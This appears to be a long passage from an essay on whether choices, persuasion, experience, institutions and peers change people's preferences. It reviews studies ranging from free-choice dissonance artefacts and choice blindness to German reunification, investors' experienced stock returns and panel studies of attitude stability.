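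Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that the gap would widen even if nobody's preferences changed. They assumed only that people's ratings and choices both partly reflect what they like, and that the ratings are imperfect. Suppose a woman's true liking is 6 for a toaster and 4 for a lamp. In the first rating, she slightly underrates the toaster and slightly overrates the lamp, giving both a 5. The experimenter sees a tie and asks her to choose between them, and she takes the toaster because she likes it more. When she rates them again without the earlier errors, she gives the toaster a 6 and the lamp a 4.

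| | True liking | First rating | Choice | Second rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster | 6 | 5 | Chosen | 6 | +1 |
| Lamp | 4 | 5 | Rejected | 4 | −1 |

The spread is the change in the chosen item minus the change in the rejected one:

(6 − 5) − (4 − 5) = 2.

Her true liking for the two items stayed at 6 and 4 throughout. Her choice let the experimenter predict which item's rating would rise, but it did not cause the ratings to spread apart.

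The second ratings will also contain errors, but over many women they will average 6 and 4. People sometimes choose the item they like less, and if the woman picks the lamp, the same sum gives −2. If she picks the toaster with probability *p*, the average spread is 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 2. The artefact exists only because choices carry information about what people already like, so the average spread is 1 if she picks the toaster three times out of four and zero if she chooses by tossing a coin.

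Many experiments had a control group that rated everything twice without choosing, but this did not solve the problem. To compare the groups, experimenters dropped the roughly one in four choosers who picked the item they had first ranked lower. Chen and Risen imagine two people, Jane and John, who both rank one item above another. Jane then chooses the higher-ranked item, and John chooses the lower. John probably never liked the higher-ranked item as much as Jane did. Dropping people like John from the choosing group but keeping them in the control group makes the groups differ before choosing has had any effect.

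The artefact can also produce the more specific patterns that dissonance theory predicts. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) ran a computer simulation with fixed preferences and found a clear spread after hard choices and almost none after easy ones. Dissonance theorists had long cited this pattern as evidence that people were relieving discomfort. When both items were attractive, most of the simulated change came from lower ratings of the rejected item, which also matches the theory. Some psychologists had reported a spread in people with amnesia and concluded that choosing can change liking without memory of the choice, but the artefact doesn't depend on memory either.

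To correct for this, Chen and Risen added a control group that rates everything twice before choosing. The woman in the example would rate the products 5 and 5, then 6 and 4, and then take the toaster. Her spread is again 2, but the choice cannot have caused it because she has not chosen yet when she gives the ratings. Random error and true liking affect both groups in the same way, so the experimenter can subtract the control group's average spread from the other group's. If the average spread is 2.5 for women who choose between the ratings and 2 for women who choose at the end, then choosing accounts for 0.5.

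When Chen and Risen ran this comparison, the control group did show a spread. They found no extra effect of choosing in their first experiment, and an effect of borderline significance in their second, which made the choice more important. Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that had dealt with the problem and got an effect size of *d* = 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis of conventional experiments.

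*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 artefact-free studies with 2,191 participants in total and found an effect of *d* = 0.40 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). This is about two-thirds of the size psychologists once believed. The paper found no sign of publication bias. The studies were small, averaging about 51 people each, but together they are strong evidence that choosing changes ratings.

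Whether making a choice changes later choices is less certain. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) tested this with lotteries that paid real money. Participants first chose between a target lottery and one that was clearly better or worse. For example, if the target was an even chance of £10, the alternative might be an even chance of £12 or of £8. Since almost everyone takes the better lottery, the experimenters could decide at random who would choose the target and who would reject it, without deceiving anyone. Participants then chose between the target and a third lottery that was better in some ways and worse in others. People who had chosen the target earlier picked it almost exactly as often as people who had rejected it.

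This result is clean, but it bears more on self-perception than on dissonance. Nobody has to justify taking £12 over £10, so there was no discomfort to relieve. Even a self-perception theorist could reply that people learn little about their tastes from a choice with such an obvious reason. Participants could also see the amounts and odds, whereas Ruth had to guess what either job would be like. The result gives economists some reassurance when they study simple gambles, but it provides little evidence about choices like hers.

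### Defending a choice one did not make

An experimenter could also separate the effect of choosing from existing taste by making people believe they chose an option they had rejected. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) showed 40 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For six of the pairs, the experimenter then handed participants a photograph and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. In three of those six, the experimenter used a card trick to secretly give them the face they had rejected.

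Participants detected only about a third of the swaps, even counting cases where they said afterwards that something had seemed odd. When they missed one, they explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. Psychologists call this choice blindness. The participants then went through all the pairs again, this time without swaps. They repeated their original choice 93.3 per cent of the time for pairs that had not been swapped, but only 56.6 per cent of the time for pairs that had. When they had missed the swap, the figure was 43.8 per cent, which means they chose the face they had originally rejected more often than not.

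The change also appeared when participants rated the faces one at a time at the end of the session. On a 10-point scale, they rated the face they had originally chosen 1.2 points higher than the rejected one in pairs that had not been swapped, but only 0.2 points higher in swapped pairs. The gap was smaller in swapped pairs mostly because participants gave the rejected face higher ratings. Because the pairs were swapped at random, existing tastes cannot explain this difference, and Chen and Risen's objection does not apply.

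The swap changed what participants believed they had chosen, but it also led them to hold the picture of the rejected face, look at it for longer and think up reasons for liking it. Exposure and their own arguments may therefore account for some of the effect. The choice was also a minor one, between faces that the experimenters had picked to be fairly similar, and the second round took place in the same session. People would presumably notice if a job they had chosen were swapped for another. Still, the finding suggests that people can sincerely explain a choice with reasons they made up afterwards, and that giving the explanation can help create the preference it describes.

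### Arguing against one's own view

The best-known evidence for dissonance comes from experiments on induced compliance, in which people say or write something they do not believe. In 1959 Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do a boring task, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. Those paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned that $20 was an adequate excuse for lying but $1 was not, so the students paid $1 relieved their discomfort by deciding that the task had been fun.

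Later experimenters varied freedom of choice instead of money. They told some students to write an essay against their own opinion, and asked others to write one but reminded them that they could refuse. According to the theory, students who feel free to refuse cannot blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so they should change their minds more. In 1983, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper found a very large effect, with a *d* of 2.40, but they had only 10 people in each group.

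Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues repeated that experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, with 4,898 participants (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 2024). Most laboratories told students that their university was considering a large rise in tuition fees. One group had to write arguments for the rise. A second group wrote the same kind of arguments, but only after the experimenter reminded them that it was "completely up to you" and they signed a consent form. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university to look into. The students then rated their support for the unpopular policy.

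| Group | Support after writing | Change from before |
|---|---|---|
| Free to refuse, argued for the policy | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Instructed, argued for the policy | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Free to refuse, wrote on other topics | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Freedom to refuse made no meaningful difference to support after writing (*d* = −0.03), and the confidence interval excluded anything larger than a trivial effect. People who wrote against their own view ended up more supportive of the policy than those who wrote on other topics (*d* = 0.26). The group that wrote on other topics also became half a point more favourable, without having argued for the policy. Without this control group, Vaidis and colleagues would have estimated the essay's effect at about twice its actual size.

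The results did not differ significantly between laboratories, and they held when the researchers excluded students who had refused to write or ignored the instructions. Earlier experimenters usually excluded such students, which tends to inflate the effect because the people most opposed to a policy are also the most likely to defy the instructions.

Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, replied that the experiment varied what students were told, whereas the theory concerns how free they felt. They reanalysed the data using the students' own reports of freedom and found that students who had argued for the policy moved towards it only if they reported feeling free to decline. The objection has some merit, because the instructed students rated their freedom to refuse at 4.44 on a 9-point scale, near the middle, so many of them did not feel forced.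 But the students who had received the reminder averaged 6.50, and a gap of that size should have produced some difference in attitudes if felt freedom matters as much as the theory requires. Felt freedom was also not randomly assigned, so easy-going students may both feel freer and change their minds more readily. In addition, all the students rated their freedom after reporting their attitudes.

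A second commentary, *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, supports the sceptics with evidence from outside the laboratory. Conscripts do not come to justify their service in the way dissonance theory predicts, students who go through harsher fraternity initiations do not feel more solidarity with the group, and cults tend not to survive the failure of their prophecies. Conscripts are a weak test of the theory, because the law compels them to serve and they therefore have little need to justify their service to themselves. The initiations are a better test, because students can usually decline to join.

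### Dissonance or self-perception?

For decades, psychologists treated these experiments as a contest between Festinger's theory and Bem's. The 2024 replication fits neither theory well, because both predict that freedom to choose should matter. According to Bem's self-perception theory, people infer their own opinions from their actions as an observer would, and an observer infers little about someone's opinions from what he does under orders.

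The students' feelings do not settle whether dissonance or self-perception explains the change in attitude. Students who argued against their own view, whether or not they were free to refuse, felt more uncomfortable and much more conflicted than those who wrote on other topics. Vaidis and colleagues take this as evidence against self-perception, which involves no conflict. But if people change their attitudes to relieve discomfort, discomfort should help explain the change, and it did not. Among students who were free to refuse, those who felt worse ended up less favourable to the policy. This could still fit dissonance theory if changing their minds had made students feel better, but the experimenters could not tell because they asked about feelings only once, at the end.

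Self-persuasion is a simpler explanation that fits the replication at least as well. People who spend five minutes thinking of reasons for a policy may find some of them convincing, and this should work equally well whether they were told to do this or agreed to. The idea resembles query theory, in which the reasons a person thinks of first carry the most weight. Self-persuasion may also have contributed to choice blindness, since participants had to give reasons for preferring the face in the photo they were handed.

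It is less able to explain a result from research on blind choice, which Izuma and Murayama review. Participants thought they were choosing between two holiday destinations flashed on a screen for two thousandths of a second, but the screen showed only nonsense letters. They later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had picked, but not to those a computer had picked for them. They had given no reasons for their choices, so believing they had chosen seems to have been enough to change their ratings, as self-perception theory would predict. The effect was statistically weak, however. Choosing and arguing both change attitudes a little, and more than one process is probably responsible.

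### Do paid habits last?

Nearly all of these experiments measured liking within an hour or so of the choice. Field experiments on exercise have followed people for longer, but they record what people do rather than what they like. In a study published in 2009, the economists Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy paid university students to use a gym. One group received $25 for going once in a week. Another received the same $25, plus $100 for going eight more times over the next four weeks. After the payments stopped, students in the second group kept going about twice as often as before the experiment, while attendance in the other groups hardly changed. The whole increase came from students who had not been regular gym users.

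Contrary to one prediction from self-perception theory, students who exercised for $100 did not, on average, lose interest once they were no longer paid. The payment was an obvious explanation for their behaviour, so they might have concluded that they were exercising for the money and stopped caring about exercise without it.

Later trials have found smaller effects. Dan Acland and Matthew Levy used a similar scheme with students at Berkeley. After the payments ended, attendance stayed higher by about a quarter of a visit a week, but most of that gain had disappeared by the time the students returned from the winter holiday. Heather Royer, Mark Stehr and Justin Sydnor paid employees of a large American company to use its gym for four weeks and found only a small lasting effect. When they also let employees stake their own money on continuing, some did, and the effect was still detectable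 several years later. The same three economists and Mariana Carrera offered new gym members $30 or $60 for nine visits in their first six weeks. The payments made little difference to attendance during the six weeks and none afterwards.

The largest test came in 2021, when Katy Milkman and colleagues tried 54 four-week programmes on about 61,000 members of an American gym chain. The programmes included small payments, reminders and bonuses for returning after a missed workout. Nearly half of the programmes increased gym visits while they ran, but only 8 per cent had a measurable effect afterwards. This suggests that Charness and Gneezy's result is the exception, and that four weeks of going to the gym is usually too short to make people carry on without the incentive. However, many of the programmes relied on rewards worth very little, so the results don't show whether $100 would also fail.

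When people keep exercising after the payments end, it is hard to tell what has changed. Economists model acquired tastes by assuming that past consumption makes later consumption more rewarding, which would fit a student who has come to enjoy exercise. But she might also go out of habit, without thinking about it, or because she has learned to use the machines and each visit is less trouble, or because she has discovered that exercise helps her sleep, which is a change in belief. The same uncertainty would apply to someone who keeps using a chatbot after a free trial. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to ask people how much they enjoy exercise, what they expect from it and whether they still weigh it against staying at home, both before the payments begin and long after they end.

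## How do upbringing, hardship and institutions shape preferences?

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". If two people behave differently, or one person behaves differently at 20 and at 50, an economist should look for differences in prices, incomes, information or accumulated experience. They would have looked for the same kinds of differences to explain why someone keeps going to the gym after the payments end, rather than concluding that the person had acquired a taste for exercise. On this view, a communist childhood or a stock market crash can change what people know and what they can afford, but not what they ultimately want.

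### Could everyone have the same tastes?

Stigler and Becker assume that people want most goods as a means to more basic things, such as enjoyment of music or standing among their neighbours, which they produce from goods, time and skill. Each basic thing has a "shadow price", which is the money and time a person needs to produce a little more of it. Two people with identical tastes can therefore behave differently if one gets more enjoyment from an hour of Mozart.

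This lets them explain why people who hear a lot of good music tend to want more of it. Listening builds up a skill, which they call consumption capital, so each later hour produces more enjoyment. This lowers the shadow price of that enjoyment, meaning the time and money needed to produce it, so people listen more. Each dose of heroin, by contrast, reduces the euphoria that later doses produce, so a user who wants euphoria almost regardless of how much heroin it takes will use more heroin and get less euphoria.

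They treat custom as another kind of investment. Older people change their ways less when the world around them changes. They have spent decades learning how to live in the old conditions and have fewer years left to benefit from learning anything new, so they need not be more attached to tradition to behave this way. Fashions change, in their account, because people always want social distinction, and a style confers less of it once everyone has adopted it.

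Advertising is the hardest case for Stigler and Becker. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that advertisers create new wants. Stigler and Becker reply that an advertiser makes people believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that a product will give them more of something they already wanted. If an advert convinces a man that a watch will win him respect, the shadow price of respect has fallen for him, even if nobody respects him more when he wears it.

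If a false belief counts as a lower price, it is hard to think of any persuasion that would count as a change in taste. Stigler and Becker accept that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and ask economists to judge it by how much it explains. The thesis does discourage economists from saying "tastes changed" whenever they have no other explanation. But Stigler and Becker don't explain why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart, and say they would welcome an explanation from any discipline.

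### A habit in numbers

Becker and Kevin Murphy later developed a theory of addiction in which past consumption raises the value of present consumption. A small model of the same kind shows how behaviour can change while the formula behind it stays fixed. Suppose Ruth has just discovered concerts. Let *c* be the number she attends in a year and *S* the number she attended the year before. The value to her of a little more concert-going, in dollars per concert, is

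50 + 5S − 10c.

The value of another concert falls as she attends more in one year, because she tires of it, and rises with last year's attendance, because she has learned to listen. She keeps going until another concert is worth no more than the $30 ticket. In the first year *S* is 0, so 50 − 10c = 30 and she attends two concerts. In the second year *S* is 2, so 50 + 10 − 10c = 30 and she attends three. Her friends would say she had grown fonder of music, although the formula is the same in both years.

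In this calculation Ruth ignores the future, whereas Becker and Murphy's consumer looks ahead. If Ruth gives equal weight to both years, she does best to attend four concerts in each. The fourth concert in the first year is worth only $10 to her that year, $20 less than the ticket costs, but it makes up the $20 by making each of the next year's four concerts worth $5 more.

Suppose instead that last year's attendance has no effect, but for some unrelated reason Ruth comes to like music more in the second year, so that the 50 in her formula becomes 60. She again attends two concerts and then three. With tickets at the same price in both years, nobody could tell this from a short-sighted habit. Changing the price would help, as the table shows. (A fraction of a concert makes sense as an average over many people like Ruth.)

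| What drives attendance | $30 in both years | $10, then $30 | $30, then $45, announced in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit, ignoring the future | 2, then 3 | 4, then 4 | 2, then 1.5 |
| Habit, looking ahead | 4, then 4 | 6.7, then 5.3 | 3, then 2 |
| Unrelated change in taste | 2, then 3 | 4, then 3 | 2, then 1.5 |

A year of cheap tickets increases attendance the following year only if past concerts affect current demand. The gym experiments used this method, with payments instead of discounts. An announced price rise shows whether people look ahead, because only someone who expects to enjoy fewer concerts next year has a reason to cut back now.

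Neither test can settle the dispute with Stigler and Becker. The term 5*S* could stand for skill at listening or for a stronger liking for music, and Ruth would buy the same tickets either way. An experimenter would need other evidence, such as whether Ruth hears more in a piece than she used to, or whether a course in music appreciation has the same effect as a year of concerts. Even then, an economist could keep preferences fixed by adding another variable to the formula. Whether tastes "really" change is partly a matter of definition, but how much a given experience alters later choices and opinions, and for how long, is an empirical question.

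### East and West Germans after reunification

Researchers cannot assign people to live under different governments, but the Allies' division of Germany in 1945 came close to such an experiment. East Germans lived under communism until 1990, when they joined the West German political and economic system. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) used the division in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* to test whether a political system changes what its citizens want from government. Decades of living under an intrusive state might have turned East Germans against it or convinced them that they needed it.

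Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln used data from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large household survey. In 1997 and 2002, interviewers asked who should be responsible for people's financial security when they are unemployed, ill, old, in need of care or supporting a family. The answers ran from "only the state" to "only private forces". They counted the two answers most favourable to the state as support for state responsibility. They classified people by where they had lived before reunification, even if those people had since moved.

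In 1997, East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than West Germans to favour the state, depending on the question, after adjustment for age, education, income, occupation and family. The adjustment for income matters because East Germans were poorer on average, and poorer people gain more from redistribution. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found that income explained part of the gap, as Stigler and Becker would expect, but most of the gap remained after the adjustment. The gap was wider among older people, who had spent longer under communism.

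Part of the remaining difference may have come from people's beliefs. East Germans were more likely than West Germans to agree that social conditions determine what a person can achieve in life. Someone who thinks people become poor through no fault of their own has a reason to want a generous state, even if she cares no more about the poor than her neighbour does. Living under communism may have changed people's expectations as well as their wants, the same distinction as in the example of Ruth's two jobs.

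Between 1997 and 2002 the two groups became more alike. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that the difference would almost disappear in 20 to 40 years if the trend continued in a straight line. They attributed about a third of the convergence to younger people replacing older ones and the rest to individuals changing their minds.

The trend did not continue after 2002. When the interviewers repeated the questions in 2017, 48 per cent of East Germans and 35 per cent of West Germans thought the state should provide for families. The gap on illness had narrowed by only 1.5 points in 15 years, and at that rate would take another 98 years to close. Only the gap on unemployment was closing quickly. The 2,327 people who answered in all three years showed no significant convergence after 2002 on any of the five questions. West Germans had also moved towards the East German position, so East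 Germans getting used to capitalism cannot fully explain the convergence.

On a wider range of subjects, the two halves of the country have grown closer. Gallup compared public opinion on 53 indicators and found that the average gap fell from 4.9 percentage points in 2008–2010 to 2.2 points. The lasting disagreement over the welfare state may therefore be unusual.

### What parents pass on

The 2017 survey also included people born in the 1990s, who had never lived under communism. Those with at least one East German parent were more likely to want the state to support families, and there was weaker evidence that they were more likely to want it to support people in old age. On the other three questions, the differences were small and could have been due to chance. Being born in the East made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for the parents' origin, so parents may matter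 more than neighbours and schools. Young people in both halves of the country tended to favour state support if their parents did.

Children may share their parents' views for several reasons. Parents may argue for the welfare state at dinner, or children may live in the same circumstances and draw the same conclusions. Children also inherit their parents' genes, which could influence how much security a person wants. But the difference between children of East and West German parents is harder to explain genetically, unless the two populations already differed before Germany was divided or the people who left the East differed from those who stayed.

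Random assignment, as in the carrot-juice experiment, would separate upbringing from inheritance more cleanly. For example, researchers could randomly choose which children get mentors, then compare the generosity or patience of children with and without mentors years later.

### Was the German division a fair test?

The German comparison depends on the two populations having been alike in 1945. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln note that average incomes in the two areas were nearly identical before the war, at 1,203 marks a head in both in 1928. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, reply that the areas on either side of the later border already differed on many other social and economic measures before the war. The war and the occupying armies also affected the two sides differently. About a fifth of the East German population fled to the West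 before the Wall went up in 1961, and they were not typical of those who stayed.

The flight to the West is the most serious of these problems, because people who disliked state control had an obvious reason to go. Those who stayed could have favoured the state even if communism had changed no one's mind. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that a difference due only to who left would have persisted after reunification, whereas the actual difference shrank. This is a good reply for the years up to 2002, when many individuals changed their answers, but it is less persuasive now that individuals have largely stopped changing them.

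The wider gap among older people is also weaker evidence than it seems, because selective emigration could produce the same pattern. Older East Germans had spent longer under communism, but they had also been adults while it was still possible to leave.

The timing is also a problem, because interviewers first asked the questions seven years after reunification. By then East Germans had lived through rapid privatisation and mass unemployment, which could have increased their support for state help. Adjusting for regional unemployment reduces the estimated difference in 1997 by roughly a quarter to a third. Communism probably did make people more favourable to the state, since the change among individuals is hard to explain otherwise, but the 15 to 18 points also include the effects of emigration and of the economic changes of the 1990s.

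### Investors who lived through bad markets

Economic shocks can affect the preferences of people who live under the same institutions. Many Americans believe that people who grew up in the Great Depression stayed wary of shares for life. A simple comparison of generations cannot test this, because people born in 1920 are always 30 years older than those born in 1950 and differ from them in many other ways.

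In *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel compared older and younger Americans at different times. In the early 1980s, young adults had seen mostly poor stock returns, while older people had also lived through better decades. In the 1960s, young adults had seen mainly good returns, while older people remembered the Depression. If experience matters, young people should have been less inclined to own shares, relative to older people, in the early 1980s than in the 1960s, and Malmendier and Nagel found that they were. Age alone cannot explain why the gap between young and old changed with the returns each group had lived through.

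Malmendier and Nagel used a national survey of household finances from 1964 to 2007 and, for each household, averaged the yearly stock returns since the head of the household was born. They estimated from the data how much weight to give each year, and recent years counted most. They also adjusted for age, wealth, income and the year of the survey. Gorman (2009) summarises the results for data up to 2004 in *Depression Babies and Risk-Taking*. Households at the 90th percentile of experienced returns were 10.6 percentage points more likely to own shares than those at the 10th percentile, a large difference given that only 28.5 per cent of the population owned shares.

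The crash of 2008 shows how the calculation works. American shares lost about 36 per cent of their real value that year, compared with an average annual gain of 8.2 per cent since 1871, a difference of about 44 points. For a 30-year-old, the weight on that one year was 6.7 per cent, and

0.067 × 44 ≈ 3.

The crash therefore lowered the average return she had experienced by about 3 points. Malmendier and Nagel estimated that this would cut share ownership among people of her age by about 6 percentage points, from around 20 per cent. The effect would be half as large for 60-year-olds, who have more years to average over. The weight on 2008 would fall to 3.8 per cent when the younger investor reached 40 and to 1.7 per cent at 60.

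The study was not designed to show whether bad returns make people dislike risk or just expect less from shares. Two results point towards expectations. In the published version of *Depression Babies*, people who had lived through low stock returns were more pessimistic about future ones. Poor stock returns also put people off shares but not long-term bonds, while poor bond returns did the reverse. People who had become more timid about risk in general should have avoided both. But those who had lived through poor stock returns might still have come to dislike shares in particular, much as people come to dislike a logo they have seen beside unpleasant pictures.

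If experience affected investors' choices by changing their expectations, Stigler and Becker can accept the finding, since they allow experience to provide information. But the full record of stock returns is available to everyone, and investors gave extra weight to the returns they had lived through. *Depression Babies* is therefore better evidence that personal history influences choices than that it changes tastes.

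Two smaller studies help show when the effect occurs. In *Does Experiencing a Crash Make All the Difference?* (2018), an investment experiment, participants who went through a crash held 6 per cent less of their assets in stocks on average than those who did not. Cordes and Dierkes (2017), in *About depression babies and red diaper babies*, found that economic growth over a person's lifetime predicted share ownership among Germans raised in the West, but not among those raised in the East, who had lived in a market economy only since reunification. People in the East would have learned little about shares from growth under communism, so this result also fits an explanation based on what people learn.

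### Shoppers who move house

The economists Bart Bronnenberg, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Matthew Gentzkow studied brand preferences among Americans who had moved between states, because moving changes a shopper's surroundings but not her past. A brand of coffee may dominate one state and sell poorly in another, so the economists compared what migrants bought with what people bought in the migrants' old and new states.

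When people moved to another state, about 60 per cent of the gap between their old and new states' brand purchases disappeared from their shopping immediately. Prices, advertising and what the shops stock can explain a change that fast. The remaining 40 per cent faded over decades. For example, suppose 60 per cent of coffee buyers choose a certain brand in one state and 20 per cent choose it in another. A family that moved from the first state to the second would buy that brand about 36 per cent of the time at first, and less often as the years passed.

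Migrants and their new neighbours have the same products and prices available to them, so current prices cannot explain the remaining differences in what they buy. Stigler and Becker could still attribute these differences to consumption capital, but it is less plausible that years of drinking one brand of coffee give a person a skill that is useless with another. Habit and a liking for the familiar seem more likely explanations. The three economists calculated that such preferences could help the first brand in a market keep its lead for a very long time.

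### Taxes that change what people like

Samuel Bowles's 1998 survey gathered evidence that economic institutions shape people's values. In 2012, he and Sandra Polanía-Reyes argued that a tax alters the social setting in which people form their preferences, whereas the usual economic analysis assumes that a tax changes what people buy and leaves their preferences the same. On their account, markets, taxes and rules set the terms on which people can get what they want, and also influence what they come to want by affecting how they deal with one another.

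In *For climate economics, preferences can and should be treated as endogenous*, Konc, Mattauch and Stern (2022) apply the idea to climate policy. In one of the models they describe, consumers choose between a high-carbon good and a low-carbon one. A carbon tax raises the price of the high-carbon good, so people buy less of it. People's tastes also depend partly on what their friends and neighbours consume, so as some people switch, others come to like the low-carbon good more and switch too. In their simulations, this second effect made the tax 38 per cent more effective. A tax that would have cut high-carbon consumption by 10 per cent with fixed preferences would cut it by nearly 14 per cent, so a government could reach the same target with a lower tax.

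The 38 per cent comes from a simulation that assumed tastes spread between people, so it shows how much changing preferences could matter for policy, rather than how much they do change. Policies can also shift preferences in the wrong direction. Konc and colleagues cite research on schemes that charge buyers of polluting transport and reward buyers of cleaner transport. These schemes can make the cleaner option more attractive by suggesting that it is the normal choice, but they can also weaken people's own motivation to protect the environment.

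Infrastructure may shape preferences in the same way as a tax. Konc and colleagues suggest that people who grow up in a city where cycling is easy may like cycling more as adults, so a cycle path would have benefits beyond its effect on today's traffic. Stigler and Becker would reply that those people are simply better at cycling. To predict whether adults in a car-dependent city will also come to like cycling, a planner needs to know how much preferences change in adulthood.

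### Do adults keep changing their minds?

Sociologists have argued about whether adults change their views or keep the ones they grew up with, using surveys in which the same people answered the same questions several times. In 1972, over 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage, and within three decades so few did that a major national survey dropped the question. Millions of people may have changed their minds, or most may have kept the views they grew up with while older Americans died and younger ones with different views took their place.

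Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, turned the two possibilities into equations. In the active updating model, a person's answer in one interview is the previous answer plus the effect of anything that has happened since:

answer now = previous answer + new influences.

In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed baseline, and events move the answer away from it only for a while:

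answer now = fixed baseline + temporary influences.

Both accounts allow people to give different answers in different years, so researchers need a third interview to tell the accounts apart. Suppose a man is asked, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far he agrees that a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as one who does not work. He answers 3 in the first interview and 5 in the second. If he has updated his view, the best guess for the third interview is 5. If his view is settled, the two answers are equally good clues to his baseline, and the best guess is 4.

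Kiley and Vaisey analysed answers to 183 questions in the General Social Survey from American adults who were interviewed three times over about four years between 2006 and 2014. They estimated how much weight the second answer deserved relative to the first in predicting the third. They found no sign of lasting change for about 40 per cent of the questions, and only weak signs for most of the others. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, and more common in public behaviour than in private attitudes.

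Their follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021), compared the models on all three answers instead of just predicting the last one. If people update their views, answers from neighbouring interviews should be more alike than answers from the first and third, whereas settled views should make every pair about equally alike. Most questions went to three separate groups of respondents, which gave 536 sets of data. The settled model fitted better in 71 per cent of them and the updating model in 16 per cent, with the rest inconclusive.

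The results favoured updating in all three groups on only three questions, those about reading a newspaper, going to bars and having a gun in the home. The gun question is a useful check on the method, because a gun usually stays in the house once someone buys it, and the method correctly detected this lasting change.

The two studies are good evidence that adults seldom change their attitudes for good within four years. They are weaker evidence about upbringing, because an attitude already in place at the first interview could have formed in childhood or only the year before. The statistical model also cannot distinguish a stable attitude from a consistent misreading of the question. If one adult in 50 changed their mind for good each year, surveys covering only four years might detect very little change, yet nearly half of all adults would have changed their minds after 30 years.

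For this reason, *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch, 2023) used six panel studies that had followed people for much longer. Other research on such panels had found lasting changes after major life transitions. Lersch found strong evidence that people change persistently as they grow older, partly depending on their earlier experiences. But these changes were small compared with the stable differences between people, and people's answers also fluctuated considerably from year to year.

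The two sides were partly answering different questions. Kiley and Vaisey asked whether there was any lasting change that a model needed to include, and Lersch's longer surveys gave more chances to find it. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* measures how much of the lasting difference between people comes from change during the survey. If the differences people start with account for nine units of variation in their answers and lasting changes add one, change explains a tenth of the total, even if every person has changed a little. Across 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries, change was common but generally small. In the United States, it was less common among college graduates than among people without a degree.

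German reunification shows that adults can change more than this when their circumstances change. Many East Germans changed their views of the state between 1997 and 2002, when they were middle-aged or older, and then largely stopped changing them. Vaisey and Kiley suspect that lasting change in adults mostly follows major public events, and reunification was an unusually large one because it replaced East Germany's whole political and economic system. Most American adults in the General Social Survey had experienced nothing similar, which may partly explain why their answers were so stable.

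## How do other people shape what a person wants?

Few adults live through anything like German reunification, but most see every day what their friends and colleagues do, and many start doing the same. Suppose Ruth had no interest in running until she joined the bank. Several of her colleagues run together after work on Thursdays, and within a few months she is running with them.

Four processes could explain this. Ruth may have learned from her colleagues' choice that running is probably more enjoyable than it looks, since busy people give up an evening for it. She may be complying because she thinks they would find her unsociable if she stayed away. She may have internalised a norm, so she now believes people ought to keep fit and would feel ashamed to stop. Or she may be seeking status, because the senior bankers run and she wants to seem like one of them. Nobody could tell which process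 is at work by watching the Thursday run, but it affects what would make her stop going.

| Process | What has changed for Ruth | What would make her stop |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Her belief about what running is like | Finding out that her colleagues hate it |
| Complying | The social cost of staying at home | Her colleagues ceasing to notice or care |
| Internalising a norm | What she thinks is right | Little that her colleagues do |
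| Seeking status | The impression she gives by running | The most junior staff taking it up |

Only internalising a norm clearly gives Ruth a new want. In the other cases, she wants the same things as before, such as a pleasant evening or her colleagues' respect, and has come to see running as a way to get them. Stigler and Becker explained fashion in this way. One process can also lead to another. For example, Ruth might start running to avoid disapproval and come to enjoy it after doing it every week.

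*Intricate Dawn or Window for Rapid, Transformative Change* (Iversen, Barooah and colleagues, 2026), a study of rural Bangladesh, defines two kinds of norms. A descriptive norm is a belief about what people in a group do, such as "most people here leave at seven." An injunctive norm is a shared belief about what they ought to do, such as "nobody should leave before the boss." Ruth can learn from a descriptive norm, but she needs to fear disapproval only if there is an injunctive one.

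### Why friends resemble each other

Runners tend to have friends who run, but influence is only one possible explanation. People often befriend those who already resemble them, which sociologists call homophily. Friends also share surroundings that can make running easier, such as an office with showers. In 2009 Sinan Aral, Lev Muchnik and Arun Sundararajan studied how a mobile service spread among 27 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger, and found that homophily accounted for more than half of what had looked like influence between friends.

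Ethan Cohen-Cole and Jason Fletcher had made a similar point in 2008. Other researchers had argued that obesity spreads between friends, and Cohen-Cole and Fletcher applied the same kind of analysis to acne, headaches and height in American teenagers, which are unlikely to spread that way. All three appeared to be contagious, but the effects shrank and lost statistical significance once Cohen-Cole and Fletcher accounted for the teenagers' shared surroundings.

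Ruth's colleagues affect how much she runs, and she also affects how much they run. In 1993 the economist Charles Manski showed that this mutual influence makes some explanations impossible to tell apart, even if nobody chose their colleagues. He called this the reflection problem, because a group's average behaviour moves with its members' behaviour the way a mirror image moves with the person in front of it.

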